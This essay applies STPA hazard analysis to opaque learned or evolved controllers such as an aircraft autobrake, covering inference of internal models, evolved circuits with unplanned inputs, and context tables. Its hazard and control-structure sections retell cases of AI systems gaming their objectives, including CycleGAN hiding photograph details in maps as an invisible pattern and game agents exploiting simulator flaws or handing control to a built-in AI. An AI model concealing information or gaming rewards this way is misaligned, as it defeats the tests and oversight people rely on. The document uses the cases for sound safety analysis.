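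The internal model principle calls for a model of the disturbance, so the controller need not contain a model of the aircraft. *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (2014) divides the design task into building the disturbance generator's dynamics into the controller and making the whole loop stable. Versions for nonlinear systems exist, but according to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) they need several further conditions, including stability of the part of the process that the output does not reveal. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues examine a more abstract version and find one of its assumptions hard to motivate.

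Engineers can use the principle to infer part of an opaque design from its behavior. If the autobrake holds its deceleration exactly on every constant slope, even as the brakes wear, something inside it probably works as an integrator, even if nobody can find it. The inference is not certain because a neural network is not linear and no test lasts long enough to establish an error of exactly zero. The principle does not apply to controllers that tolerate some error, such as a thermostat that lets the room temperature drift within a band. It also does not cover the autobrake's most important decision, whether to brake at all, because a landing is not a disturbance to cancel.

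### Controllers that pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result for agents that can carry out many different instructions. They assume an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, has at least two actions, and faces fixed probabilities of moving between states. The agent sees the current state completely, and its policy takes a goal as input. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. In their example, a maintenance robot may either carry out a series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

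From such an agent's choices alone, one can estimate each transition probability P in its environment with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent either-or goals. For example, to estimate how likely braking on a wet runway is to cause a skid, one could let the agent choose between "at most k skids in n attempts" and "more than k". A competent agent pursues the more likely outcome, so the value of k at which its choice switches gives a rough estimate of the probability. The agent must therefore have learned how its environment behaves, whatever its architecture. This counts against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representations because the world is its own best model.

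The guarantee is weaker for rare events because the possible error is larger relative to the probability. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the estimate of a probability of 0.5 is within about 0.11 of the true value. For a probability of 0.01, the bound is about 0.02, so the estimate could be zero or three times the true value. Richens and colleagues note that a competent agent may never have learned such rare transitions, which are often the ones that worry hazard analysts. The method can still work when the competence assumption is broken. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, but the researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

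The theorem does not apply to the autobrake, which has one task and no input for setting another, so it cannot be given the choices that the method relies on. The satellite controller in *LeLaR* accepts different target directions, but only one at a time, and for single goals (n = 1) the bound is useless. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimises only the immediate result of its next action needs no model. They construct one that is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so they cannot be inferred from its behaviour. An AI agent that runs a chemical plant from written instructions would come much closer to meeting the theorem's assumptions.

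Even then, the theorem concerns knowledge of how states change, while knowledge of the current state matters most in STPA. An agent that sees the current state completely cannot make the Mars Polar Lander's mistake of registering a landing while still in the air. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. Richens and colleagues caution that they have shown only that the information is present in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Because they assume the agent is competent in the real environment, their method recovers the real probabilities, not the agent's mistaken ones. They can recover a mistaken model if they assume instead that the agent acts competently by the standards of its own model, but this already assumes that the agent has a model.

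### A wrong belief or a wrong rule

Suppose engineers accept that the autobrake has a process model and try to work out its contents from the autobrake's behaviour. Let h be the history of feedback so far, m the part of the controller that turns this history into a belief, and g the rule that turns the belief into a command:

command = g(m(h))

Any function f that relabels the beliefs without merging any of them has an inverse f⁻¹. A second controller can therefore hold the belief f(m(h)) and use a rule that applies f⁻¹ and then g. Its command is g(f⁻¹(f(m(h)))), which equals g(m(h)). The two controllers give the same command after every possible history, so no test that records only feedback and commands can tell them apart, however long it runs.

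For example, a thermostat that should keep a room at 22 degrees switches the heating off when its accurate sensor reads 20, so the room is too cold. It may have what STPA calls a flawed control algorithm, taking the reading as the temperature but comparing it with a threshold of 20. Or it may have a flawed process model, adding 2 degrees to the reading (the function f) and comparing the result with the correct threshold of 22. Both versions behave identically, heating the room at a reading of 19 and stopping at 20. This ambiguity most affects STPA's fourth step, where the analyst has to say which flaw caused an unsafe control action.

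The same behaviour can come from different pairs of process model and control algorithm. An autobrake could register "airborne" after every touchdown, follow the rule "brake when airborne", and work perfectly. Engineers also can't tell from behaviour whether a controller contains a process model at all, because they could describe any controller as having one. They could count the whole feedback history as the process model and the whole controller as the control algorithm, or count the finished command as the process model and have the control algorithm simply output it.

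If a deterministic controller receives the same current readings after two different histories but gives different commands, it must have stored something about the past. Engineers could have discovered in this way that the Mars Polar Lander's software stored a touchdown signal, but they could not have told from behaviour alone whether the stored value stood for "landed" or for something else that the software treated the same way.

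### The same problem in psychology and machine learning

Psychologists faced this problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed over whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as abstract statements. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, proved that behaviour could not settle the matter. He divided thinking into encoding a stimulus, transforming the result and producing a response. If f translates pictures into statements without losing any distinction, a theorist can turn a picture theory into a statement theory with the same predictions by applying f after encoding and f⁻¹ before responding, and adjusting the steps in between to match. In one of his examples, people judge whether a tilted letter is normal or mirror-reversed. Under a picture theory, they rotate a grid of dots in small steps. The predicted answers and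 response times are the same under a statement theory in which they change the angle in a list of lines by equally small steps.

In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) replied that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions, because differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. The reply has some force, since Anderson had to assume the imitating system could do any extra translation fast enough. Engineers who know an autobrake's processor and memory could rule out some candidates on these grounds. But this would not help with the thermostat, where the two versions differ by a single addition. Anderson thought direct evidence from inside the brain could in principle decide the question. Neural networks are much easier to inspect than brains, and experiments that read beliefs out of networks depend on this.

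Goals are as hard to infer as beliefs. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a person's behaviour into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. They show that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, a planner that maximises a reward function produces the same behaviour as one that minimises the negative of that function.

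A preference for simplicity does not rule out the autobrake that brakes when "airborne". Armstrong and Mindermann show that reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost no complexity, and that some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as a planner that ignores its goal and always produces the observed behaviour. They conclude that observers need assumptions they cannot get from observation. Engineers have one such assumption for the autobrake because they know its purpose from the specification, but they cannot learn from that document how the device arrives at its commands.

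People face the same ambiguity in everyday life. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), participants explained a simulated person's choice of where to eat by suggesting that the person preferred one doughnut shop, did not know that the other was open, or wrongly thought that a noodle shop was open. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports that the motives of artificial agents in a navigation task could be inferred from behaviour almost perfectly, but their belief systems less than half the time.

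### When the difference matters

As long as nobody alters the thermostat, the two versions behave the same. This holds even if the sensor is faulty, because both still respond to the reading in the same way. Their behavior diverges when a change affects only the belief or only the rule.

| Change | Trusts the reading, threshold 20: heating stops at a reading of | Adds 2 degrees, threshold 22: heating stops at a reading of |
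|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| The sensor starts to read one degree high | 20 | 20 |
| A technician sets the threshold to 22, as specified | 22 | 20 |
| A technician replaces the sensor unit, including any correction stored in it | 20 | 22 |

Each repair works for one version of the thermostat but leaves the house with the other version too cold. The last row assumes that the sensor unit does the addition, as a modern sensor with its own software might. A second device that used the thermostat's temperature estimate would also reveal the difference. When the sensor reads 20, a wall display connected to the thermostat would show 20 in one house and 22 in the other.

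The same difficulty arises if an opaque autobrake brakes late on wet runways and the airline fits a new wheel-speed sensor with its own filtering. The new sensor will help if the old filtering made the autobrake detect the landing late. If the autobrake detected the landing on time but followed a rule that delayed braking, the new sensor will make no difference, or may disrupt a correction that worked on dry runways.

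Some controllers use an internal model to work out the best action each time, instead of following a fixed rule. A change in the outside world can be enough to reveal a difference between two such models. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. Two possible internal models agree on everything observed so far. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Under one model, the chance of a good outcome for these patients is 20% with A and 80% with B. Under the other, it is 80% with A and 40% with B. The AI would choose B in the first case and A in the second, and the doctors cannot tell from its record which model it has.

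An AI's past behaviour is sometimes enough to rule out a decision in a new situation. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which this is possible, assuming that the AI correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the old environment and always picks what it calculates to be best. The doctors have a better chance of predicting what the AI will do if the new situation was already common in the data, for example if most of the earlier patients happened to have the blood pressure that the drug produces. Similarly, a brake controller that planned in this way would be more predictable after a change of tyres if its tests had included many landings with similar grip.

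## Hazards and the control structure of a design nobody can trace

An analyst can begin STPA without settling whether the opaque autobrake has a process model. Step one identifies what must not happen to the aircraft, and it hardly changes for an opaque controller. Step two produces a control structure that looks as complete as it would for readable software, but some of its arrows may be wrong or missing.

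### Hazards that name no component

A hazard in STPA must not name a component such as the brakes. Leveson and Thomas explain that a team that starts with "brake failure" on its list will look for ways the brakes can fail, and may overlook an accident in which they work properly. The wording should be general enough for one hazard to cover broken parts, design errors, flawed requirements and human mistakes.

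The rule also makes step one suitable for an opaque design, because the analyst can write down a hazard such as too little deceleration on landing (H-4.1) before anyone has chosen between a hand-written program and a neural network. Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to their three AI systems and asked whether the opacity of the models would force major changes to the method. They found that its concepts and steps carried over with a few adaptations. This finding comes from doing the analyses and reflecting on the process, so it is good evidence that analysts can complete the steps but weak evidence about how many hazards they overlook.

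### Harm that comes with the working principle

Somebody still has to think of each hazard. Leveson and Thomas derived the ten narrower versions of H-4 by asking what has to be controlled on the ground, and they answered deceleration, acceleration and steering. That answer rests on an ordinary understanding of what brakes do. Suppose the opaque autobrake stops the aircraft in the required distance by pulsing the brakes rapidly, and the pulses happen to match a natural frequency of the landing gear. Every stop meets the specification while the gear slowly cracks. None of the ten narrower hazards covers this. A broader hazard on the same list, loss of airframe integrity, does, but an analyst who has never thought of braking as a source of vibration has no reason to connect that hazard to the autobrake.

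Harm from an unexpected working principle can also fall outside the list. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, retells the case of CycleGAN, a program trained to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. Training rewarded the program when the reconstructed photograph matched the original. Street maps omit most of what a photograph shows, yet the reconstructions were very detailed. One reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed the roof as plain grey. Chu and colleagues found in 2017 that the program was encoding the photograph's details in the map as a faint pattern that people could not see.

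An analyst working on such a map-maker would list wrong roads and missing buildings. Leveson and Thomas give the loss of sensitive information as an example of a loss, but few people would associate it with a street map that looks correct. An agency that published the maps and kept the photographs secret would still be disclosing the photographs through the maps.

In STPA, an analyst who finds an unsafe control action in step three that leads to none of the listed hazards should add a hazard or revise the existing ones. This could reveal the cracking landing gear if somebody asks what happens when the brakes pulse at the wrong rate, but it probably wouldn't reveal the hidden photographs, because a map that looks correct gives nobody a reason to ask a similar question.

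The engineer who chose the working principle of a conventional design usually knows its side effects. For example, someone who installs a radio altimeter knows that it transmits. Nobody chose the working principle of an opaque design, so engineers have to take measurements to find its side effects. They can compare its heat, vibration, radio noise and data output with those of a conventional device that does the same job. An unexplained difference would be a reason to reopen the list of hazards.

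### From responsibility to feedback

In step two, Leveson and Thomas derived the brake computer's required process model and feedback from its responsibilities, so their table also applies to the opaque design. The computer still needs wheel speeds to detect a skid and weight-on-wheels switches to detect a landing. If nobody had wired those switches to the autobrake, the analyst would notice the fault without knowing how the computer works internally.

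But the table does not describe the device. A wiring diagram can confirm that the wheel-speed signal reaches the autobrake, but not that the brake command depends on it. The autobrake might ignore an input listed in the table or respond to something the table omits.

An ignored input can make a design look safer than it is. Suppose the diagram of an autobrake shows two separate signs of a landing, wheel speed and weight on wheels. Engineers and reviewers would count on both, but the autobrake responds only to wheel speed. On a very wet runway, the tyres may skim over the water and hardly turn. The brakes would then stay off even though the weight-on-wheels switches correctly indicated a landing.

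An unlisted input may seem far-fetched in a device with a few labelled wires. Two experiments in electronics show how it can arise.

### A circuit with unconnected cells that mattered

Adrian Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose cells engineers can reconnect by loading new settings. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone, holding its output at 0 volts for one and 5 volts for the other. It could use a 10-by-10 block of cells in one corner of the chip. Thompson allowed no clock or external timing parts, either of which would have made the task easy. Without them, the circuit had to distinguish the tones using cells that each react in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts 100,000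 nanoseconds.

The algorithm began with 50 random settings. It loaded each candidate onto the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored it by the difference between the average output voltages. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts with no visible delay.

Thompson tested which cells mattered by holding them at constant values, keeping each one fixed if the circuit still worked as well. The working part of the circuit used only 32 of the 100 cells. Some cells affected performance even though no chain of connections led from them to the output. Fixing one of these in the top left corner caused only stray pulses or a slight delay, while fixing another at the bottom right severely disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells acted through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic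 coupling with their neighbours. An engineer tidying the circuit diagram could have mistaken them for leftovers and deleted them.

The circuit's behavior also depended on temperature, although it had no temperature sensor. During the experiment the chip's case stayed within about 5 degrees of 31.2 °C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly across that 10-degree range. Thompson then heated it to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. For a small part of the time, the output for the 10-kilohertz tone dropped to 0 volts when the chip was hot, and the output for the 1-kilohertz tone jumped to 5 volts when it was cold. A control structure based on the circuit's specification would show the tone as an input but omit the temperature.

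Finally, Thompson loaded the last generation of circuits into a different corner of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another from the same generation came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, the algorithm had restored perfect performance. The best circuit therefore relied to a modest degree on peculiarities of the silicon under it. It was harder to establish how the circuit measured time. Neither a later simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced its behaviour.

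### An oscillator that picked up radio signals

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a similar search for a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady wave. The genetic algorithm could connect ten transistors in any way through a board of electronic switches, but it had no capacitors, which normally set an oscillator's timing. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so the scoring formula also rewarded a strong output of any kind, even noise, to give the search a starting point.

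Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well even though an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The waves were steady enough over each 2-millisecond test to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when somebody brought a hand close and fell again if that person was earthed.

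Some of the real oscillators depended on the laboratory too. Despite high-quality power supplies and extensive filtering, they stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Reloading the circuit made it work again, with the iron on or off, unless the board's switches were set in a different order from before. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that needed the oscilloscope because electricity flowed through it to earth. They stopped working when someone unplugged it, so an engineer who checked such a circuit with that oscilloscope would always see it work.

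In STPA terms, Thompson's circuit was a sensor and Bird and Layzell's was a source of signals, but an evolved controller, such as an autobrake circuit, could acquire the same kind of dependence. If electric pumps started after touchdown on every test landing and made the supply voltage dip slightly, the circuit might apply the brakes in response to the dip. The control structure would still show wheel speed and weight on wheels as the signs of a landing, with no arrow from the pumps.

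### Unplanned information in software

Both experiments ran the search on physical hardware, without the rules engineers normally impose on circuits. A conventional digital chip has a clock that gives every signal time to settle before the next step, so small electrical differences rarely matter. An AI-written program running on such a chip is very unlikely to pick up radio waves. Circuits without a clock are unusual, but researchers still evolve them. *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) describes a way to evolve them on a modern FPGA in hours to days, where older methods of reloading the chip would have taken years.

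Bird and Layzell argue that a search in simulation cannot, in practice, produce a new kind of sensor, because the programmers decide beforehand what can affect what. An analyst should therefore find out whether the search ran on hardware or in simulation. The developers can answer this even if nobody understands the finished design.

Simulation removes physical surprises but not all unplanned information. One experiment in the collection by Dharna and colleagues trained a controller to play the video game *Doom* inside a neural network that imitated the game. The controller had access to the network's internal state and learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from ever completing a fireball. These movements exploited a flaw in the imitation, so they would not have worked in the real game.

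In another experiment, one program adjusted the forces on a simulated robot while two others learned to control the robot. The first program was supposed to challenge both learners fairly, but its reward depended on the gap between their scores. It appeared to tell them apart, applying stronger forces to one and making the task easier for the other. The researchers never fully established how it did this, but the two learners may have moved the robot into different positions, which would have identified them. If so, an arrow labelled "robot position" in the control structure would be correct, but an analyst would not guess that the position also revealed which learner was controlling the robot.

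The diagram can also omit a whole controller. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about software agents learning to fight small battles in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Their scores rose as expected, but they had learned to leave the area where they controlled their units, and the game's built-in AI then took over the fighting. A control structure drawn from the experiment's plan would have shown the learning agents in command and omitted the built-in AI that won the battles.

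The collection dates from 2026, but these experiments took place between 2018 and 2020. Dharna and colleagues chose their cases because they were surprising, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often such cases occur. It does show that they are not confined to evolved circuits. An autobrake trained in a simulator could have the same problem. If every simulated landing began ten seconds before touchdown, the time since the start would predict touchdown as reliably as the weight-on-wheels switches, and an autobrake that only counted ten seconds would pass every test in that simulator.

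### What a missing arrow costs

Leveson and Thomas tell analysts reviewing a control structure to check that each controller has the feedback it needs for its responsibilities. This check can expose missing feedback, but not a controller's response to an extra input. Their diagrams can include inputs that are neither commands nor feedback, but the method has no procedure for discovering such an input when nobody planned it.

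The omission carries over into step four, where the analyst asks why the information a controller needs might be wrong, late or absent. For the autobrake that responds to the voltage dip, the analyst would examine the wheel-speed sensors and weight-on-wheels switches in detail but never consider the pumps. Years later, the airline might fit new pumps that start too gently to cause the dip. The engineers would find no link between the pumps and the brakes in the control structure, so they would see no need to retest the autobrake, and it would fail to engage on the next landing.

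Step three would be unaffected, because the analyst would list "The autobrake does not brake during the landing roll" as an unsafe control action, and write the constraint that forbids it, whatever the cause. But the analyst would lose the explanation, and so the chance to prevent that particular accident by keeping the old pumps or changing the autobrake. Leveson and Thomas can accept an arrow of the wrong type because a later step will examine it anyway, but that step would miss an arrow that nobody drew.

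As a simple precaution, the analyst can draw one more arrow into any opaque controller and label it "unidentified influences". Leveson and Thomas discourage vague labels when the type of information is known, but here it is unknown. The arrow would prompt the analyst to ask in step four what else could be affecting the brake command. Marking which of the listed inputs only reach the autobrake and which have changed its command in a test would also help.

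### Checks that need no theory of the design

Engineers can test whether an opaque design depends on an input by holding that input constant and checking whether the brake command still comes at the right time. Testing inputs one at a time can mislead, because if either of two inputs is enough to trigger the brakes, each will seem unnecessary. Thompson had a related problem with his circuit. Fixing certain cells individually made too little difference for his automatic test to detect, but fixing all of them together had a noticeable effect.

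An autobrake with three inputs has only eight combinations of live and frozen inputs, so engineers can test them all. The most revealing test freezes all three at their in-flight values while the aircraft lands, with a pilot ready to brake by hand. If the autobrake still brakes, it is responding to something not in the table.

The opposite test supplies the listed inputs and nothing else. Engineers record wheel speed, weight on wheels and throttle angle during real landings, then replay the recordings to the autobrake on a workbench, where no pumps start up and there is no jolt at touchdown. If it brakes as it did in the aircraft, the listed inputs were enough for those landings. If it brakes differently, as the autobrake that relies on the voltage dip would, something is missing from the diagram. The advantage over testing one suspected input at a time is that the engineers do not have to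 guess in advance what is missing.

The autobrake that counts to ten would pass the test if every recording began ten seconds before touchdown, so the recordings should start at different times. The test could also fail to reveal that the autobrake relies on a cue hidden in a listed signal, such as electrical noise on the wheel-speed wire, if the recording reproduced that cue. Engineers can block such noise by having a separate device read the wheel speed and send the autobrake only the number.

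Other checks change the surroundings or the hardware and compare the results.

| Change | If the autobrake then behaves differently, it may depend on | Earlier circuit with this dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Enclose it in a metal box | Radio waves or other electromagnetic fields | Bird and Layzell's radio |
| Power it from a battery | Small disturbances in the aircraft's power supply | The oscillators affected by the soldering iron |
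| Heat it and cool it | Temperature | Thompson's tone circuit |
| Disconnect the test instruments and watch only the brakes | The instruments themselves | Layzell's circuits that needed the oscilloscope |
| Start its parts in a different order | Electric charge or data left over from starting up | The oscillators affected by the order of the switches |
| Replace its parts with identical models | Differences between individual parts | Bird and Layzell's oscillators, whose frequency changed by up to 30% with new transistors |

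Engineers should also check the shielding, because the soldering iron affected the oscillators despite the filters. They should measure how much of a disturbance still gets through before concluding that it has no effect.

Replacing the hardware can show that a design depends on some physical property of the original part without showing which one. *Evolution in Materio* describes another evolved oscillator whose frequency changed slightly when researchers loaded it onto a different chip. If a replacement changes nothing, a dependence may still be hidden because both parts share the relevant property, as two chips from the same batch might. Thompson proposed testing every candidate during the search on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit relying on the peculiarities of one chip would score badly. He did not think this was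 certain to work, because no set of chips covers every combination of conditions.

The same limit applies to an autobrake that has passed every check. The engineers can rule out only the influences they varied, and only over the range they tried, so the arrow for unidentified influences should stay in the diagram. If the airline replaces the pumps, its engineers should repeat the landing tests, even though the diagram shows no connection between the pumps and the brakes.

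## Unsafe control actions without knowledge of the controller's beliefs

The pumps may affect when the autobrake brakes, but not when braking is dangerous. Deceleration after V1 is a hazard whether the command came from a pilot, a line of code or a dip in the supply voltage. Of the four steps, step three is therefore probably the least affected by an opaque controller. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies the method to advanced AI systems, does not try to establish causes or check for safeguards at this stage.

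### Five parts and four types

Leveson and Thomas build each unsafe control action (UCA) from five parts: the controller, the type, the control action, the context and a link to a hazard. In "the autobrake provides the brake command during a normal take-off (H-4.3)", the type is "provides" and the context is "during a normal take-off". The analyst reads the controller and the command off the control structure, takes the hazard from step one and picks one of four types, so most of the work goes into the context. The handbook lists six UCAs for the autobrake:

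| UCA | Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not provided | The autobrake does not brake during the landing roll when armed |
| 2 | Provided | The autobrake brakes during a normal take-off |
| 3 | Too late | The autobrake starts braking more than a set number of seconds after touchdown |
| 4 | Stopped too soon | The autobrake stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed |
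| 5 | Provided | The autobrake brakes too weakly during the landing roll |
| 6 | Provided | The autobrake brakes unevenly during the landing roll, which turns the aircraft |

All six apply unchanged to the opaque autobrake because none of them mentions how the device reaches its decision. This follows from the rule that a context states the actual situation, not the controller's belief. Leveson and Thomas give "when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing" as an example of a wrongly written context, because a false belief is a possible cause of the UCA and belongs in step four. An analyst who broke this rule with readable software would only be mixing up two steps, but with the opaque autobrake they would also be guessing, since nobody knows whether it represents landings at all.

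### What "provably complete" covers

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete" but give no proof. A short argument supports the claim. In any context, a controller either gives a command or does not. If it does, the command can be wrong for the context, right but badly timed, or right and on time but applied for the wrong duration. A command of the wrong strength or direction counts as wrong for the context, which is why UCA-5 and UCA-6 have the type "provided".

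Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, needs only two types of unsafe control action, "provided" and "not provided", and can move the timing into the context. For example, "the robotic arm captures the space vehicle too early" becomes "the robotic arm captures the space vehicle while its thrusters are on". The second version is more useful because an engineer can design a check for running thrusters but not for "too early". *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) also starts from these two types and adds the other types for contexts where timing or duration matters.

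The argument is short because the categories are broad. It shows that every UCA fits one of the categories, but not that an analyst will think of it. For example, early uses of STPA did not include "applied too long". Thomas reports that it was added in 2011, after a more systematic procedure revealed UCAs that analysts had missed. Logically, those UCAs already fit under "provided". The four types also cover only what the controller commands, so the analysis does not consider a valve that sticks after a correct command until step four.

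### Context tables

That procedure is the context table, which Thomas demonstrates on the automatic doors of a train. The three hazards are that the doors close on someone in the doorway, that they open while the train is moving or outside a station, and that people cannot get out in an emergency. The analyst takes one command, such as "open the doors", and lists the variables that determine whether it is dangerous, with the possible values of each. Every combination of values is a context and gets its own row, so four variables with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 rows.

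For each row, the analyst decides whether opening the doors would lead to a hazard and whether leaving them shut would. If opening them is safe, the analyst also considers whether doing it too early or too late would be dangerous. Rows that differ only in a variable that makes no difference can be merged. Thomas uses separate tables for giving and withholding the command, but the results fit into one:

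| Train | Emergency | Position | Doorway | Contexts covered | Is opening hazardous? | Is not opening hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Any | Any | 4 | Yes | No |
| Moving | Yes | Any | Any | 4 | Yes | No, if people can escape to another car |
| Stopped | Yes | Any | Any | 4 | Only if too late | Yes |
| Stopped | No | Away from platform | Any | 2 | Yes | No |
| Stopped | No | At platform | Person in doorway | 1 | No | Yes |
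| Stopped | No | At platform | Clear | 1 | No | No |

Each "yes" yields a UCA, such as "the door controller opens the doors while the train is moving". Some answers are judgements. During a fire on a moving train, open doors could let people fall out and closed doors could trap them. Thomas's solution is to let passengers move to the next car while the train brakes. If someone is caught in the doorway away from a platform, Thomas assumes it is safer to keep the doors shut and alert the crew. In the last row, closed doors are only an inconvenience. These judgements require knowledge of trains, but not of how the door controller works internally.

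### Taking the variables from the hazards

Analysts usually take the variables for the table from the controller's process model. Thomas's slides, *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, give the door controller five variables and add the value "unknown" to each. Door position then has four values and the other variables have three, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 324 combinations. "Unknown" describes what a controller has registered, since the train itself is always either moving or stopped. Without that value, there are 48 combinations, all of which describe the train.

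In *An STPA Primer* (2013), Thomas explains that the context and the process model overlap because a controller cannot act safely unless it can somehow distinguish safe contexts from unsafe ones. This reasoning shows what process model the controller needs. If the actual controller lacks one of the variables, the controller has a problem, but the table is still correct.

Removing "unknown" loses a useful case, because engineers need to decide what the doors should do if the position sensor stops working. The analyst can keep that case by adding a variable for whether the sensor works, which is a fact about the equipment.

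The hazards are the best starting point for analysing an opaque controller. The hazard "The doors open when the train is moving or not in a station" contains two variables, motion and position. Thomas extends the method to a machine that treats tumours with a proton beam. The hazard is that the beam hits a prohibited part of the patient, so the variables are the area about to be irradiated and the areas to be spared. The irradiated area depends on the beam and on the patient's position, which depends on where the table is and how the patient lies on it. Thomas calls the result a "process model hierarchy", but an analyst can derive it from the hazard and the physics of the machine, without knowing the controller's own process model.

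For the autobrake, hazards H-4.1 and H-4.3 provide the phase of the landing or take-off, whether the aircraft has passed V1, and how fast it is slowing down, which depends on brake pressure, tyre grip, weight and slope. The context in UCA-1 also includes whether the crew has armed the autobrake. This condition is not in the hazards, but the arming command is in the control structure. *An STPA Primer* also suggests looking at the feedback the controller requires and at general knowledge of the environment. Analysts can use all of these sources without knowing the controller's internal design.

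### Controllers without named commands

The train's door controller has four clearly named commands: open, stop opening, close and stop closing. Many learned policies have no comparable commands. If the opaque autobrake sets the brake pressure 50 times a second, for example, a 30-second take-off produces 1,500 pressure values, and none is labelled as a "brake" command.

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *RL-STPA* with a simulated delivery drone controlled by a neural network. They suggest that "unsafe agent actions" might be a better term than UCAs, because a learned policy does not necessarily have separate control actions. Analysing every combination of state and action at once would be intractable, so they divided the mission into phases and treated a whole behaviour, "obstacle avoidance", as a single command. This gave them four UCAs: the drone fails to avoid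 an obstacle, takes avoiding action when there is no obstacle, starts avoiding an obstacle too late, or does not turn hard enough.

This makes step three possible again, but "obstacle avoidance" is the analysts' explanation of why the drone turns. A recording of the second UCA would show only a sharp turn in empty air, and the drone might be avoiding a tree that isn't there or reacting to wind. The analysts are therefore guessing at the controller's reasons in a step that does not require it. Senczyszyn and colleagues link this UCA to the hazard that the drone cannot recover from an excessive manoeuvre. "The drone turns faster than a set rate when no obstacle is near" would cover the same danger, and anyone could check it against the flight data.

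Thomas recommends describing a continuous command in only as much detail as the analyst needs to decide whether it breaks a safety constraint. For the autobrake, "brakes" could mean applying any pressure above a threshold. But the autobrake might apply the brakes lightly, just below that threshold, for the whole take-off. This could cause too little acceleration, a hazard that Leveson and Thomas also link to UCA-2. The analyst would then need a second definition of "brakes", based on total braking during take-off. For a controller with continuous output, some UCAs have to describe behaviour over time instead of a single command.

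*UniSTPA* (2025) argues against treating a self-driving system as a single black box when one network handles everything from camera images to driving. It looks for UCAs in each module instead. This gives the analyst more actions to name, provided the design has modules whose outputs engineers can interpret. The opaque autobrake may have no such modules, in which case the analyst can name only its final output.

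### Contexts missing from the table

A computer can generate every row of a context table, so engineers only have to strike out the harmless ones. Thomas points out that the table is complete only if the analyst has found the relevant variables and values, and that the method is "not infallible". A fifth variable with two values would double the 16 rows of the train table to 32, but an analyst could not tell from the original table that a variable was missing. The list of types of unsafe control action can be complete because a command can go wrong in only a few ways, but no similar argument limits the circumstances that might make a command dangerous.

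The values can be incomplete too, and the missing ones are easy to overlook. "Open" and "closed" leave out a door that is partly open. For the autobrake, "landing" and "take-off" leave out a crew that touches down and then decides to take off again. Braking is then required at first but dangerous a few seconds later, while the aircraft is still on the runway.

Analysts can make these mistakes with any controller, but an opaque one may also give commands that no human designer would have considered. The table would need a column for pulse rate to cover the autobrake whose pulses crack the landing gear.

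The rows can also mislead analysts about how much testing is enough. A row groups situations in which braking is equally safe or unsafe, but the controller may not behave the same way in all of them. The voltage dip from the pumps does not need its own column, because the autobrake should brake after landing with or without the dip. Landings with the old and new pumps therefore share a row, even though an autobrake that relies on the dip works only with the old ones. One test may be enough to represent a row if the software is readable and uses only the variables in the table. With an opaque design, a successful test is weak evidence about other situations in the same row.

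### Constraints before causes

Engineers can invert each UCA into a controller constraint. The handbook leaves most of the numbers in the autobrake's constraints to be determined, and engineers can work them out from runway lengths, landing speeds and the aircraft's handling.

| Constraint on the autobrake | What engineers have to settle |
|---|---|
| C-1: must brake during the landing roll when armed | How to establish that the aircraft has really landed |
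| C-2: must not brake during a normal take-off | How much pressure, and over how long, counts as braking |
| C-3: must start braking soon enough after touchdown | The longest acceptable delay |
| C-4: must not stop braking before taxi speed | The taxi speed |
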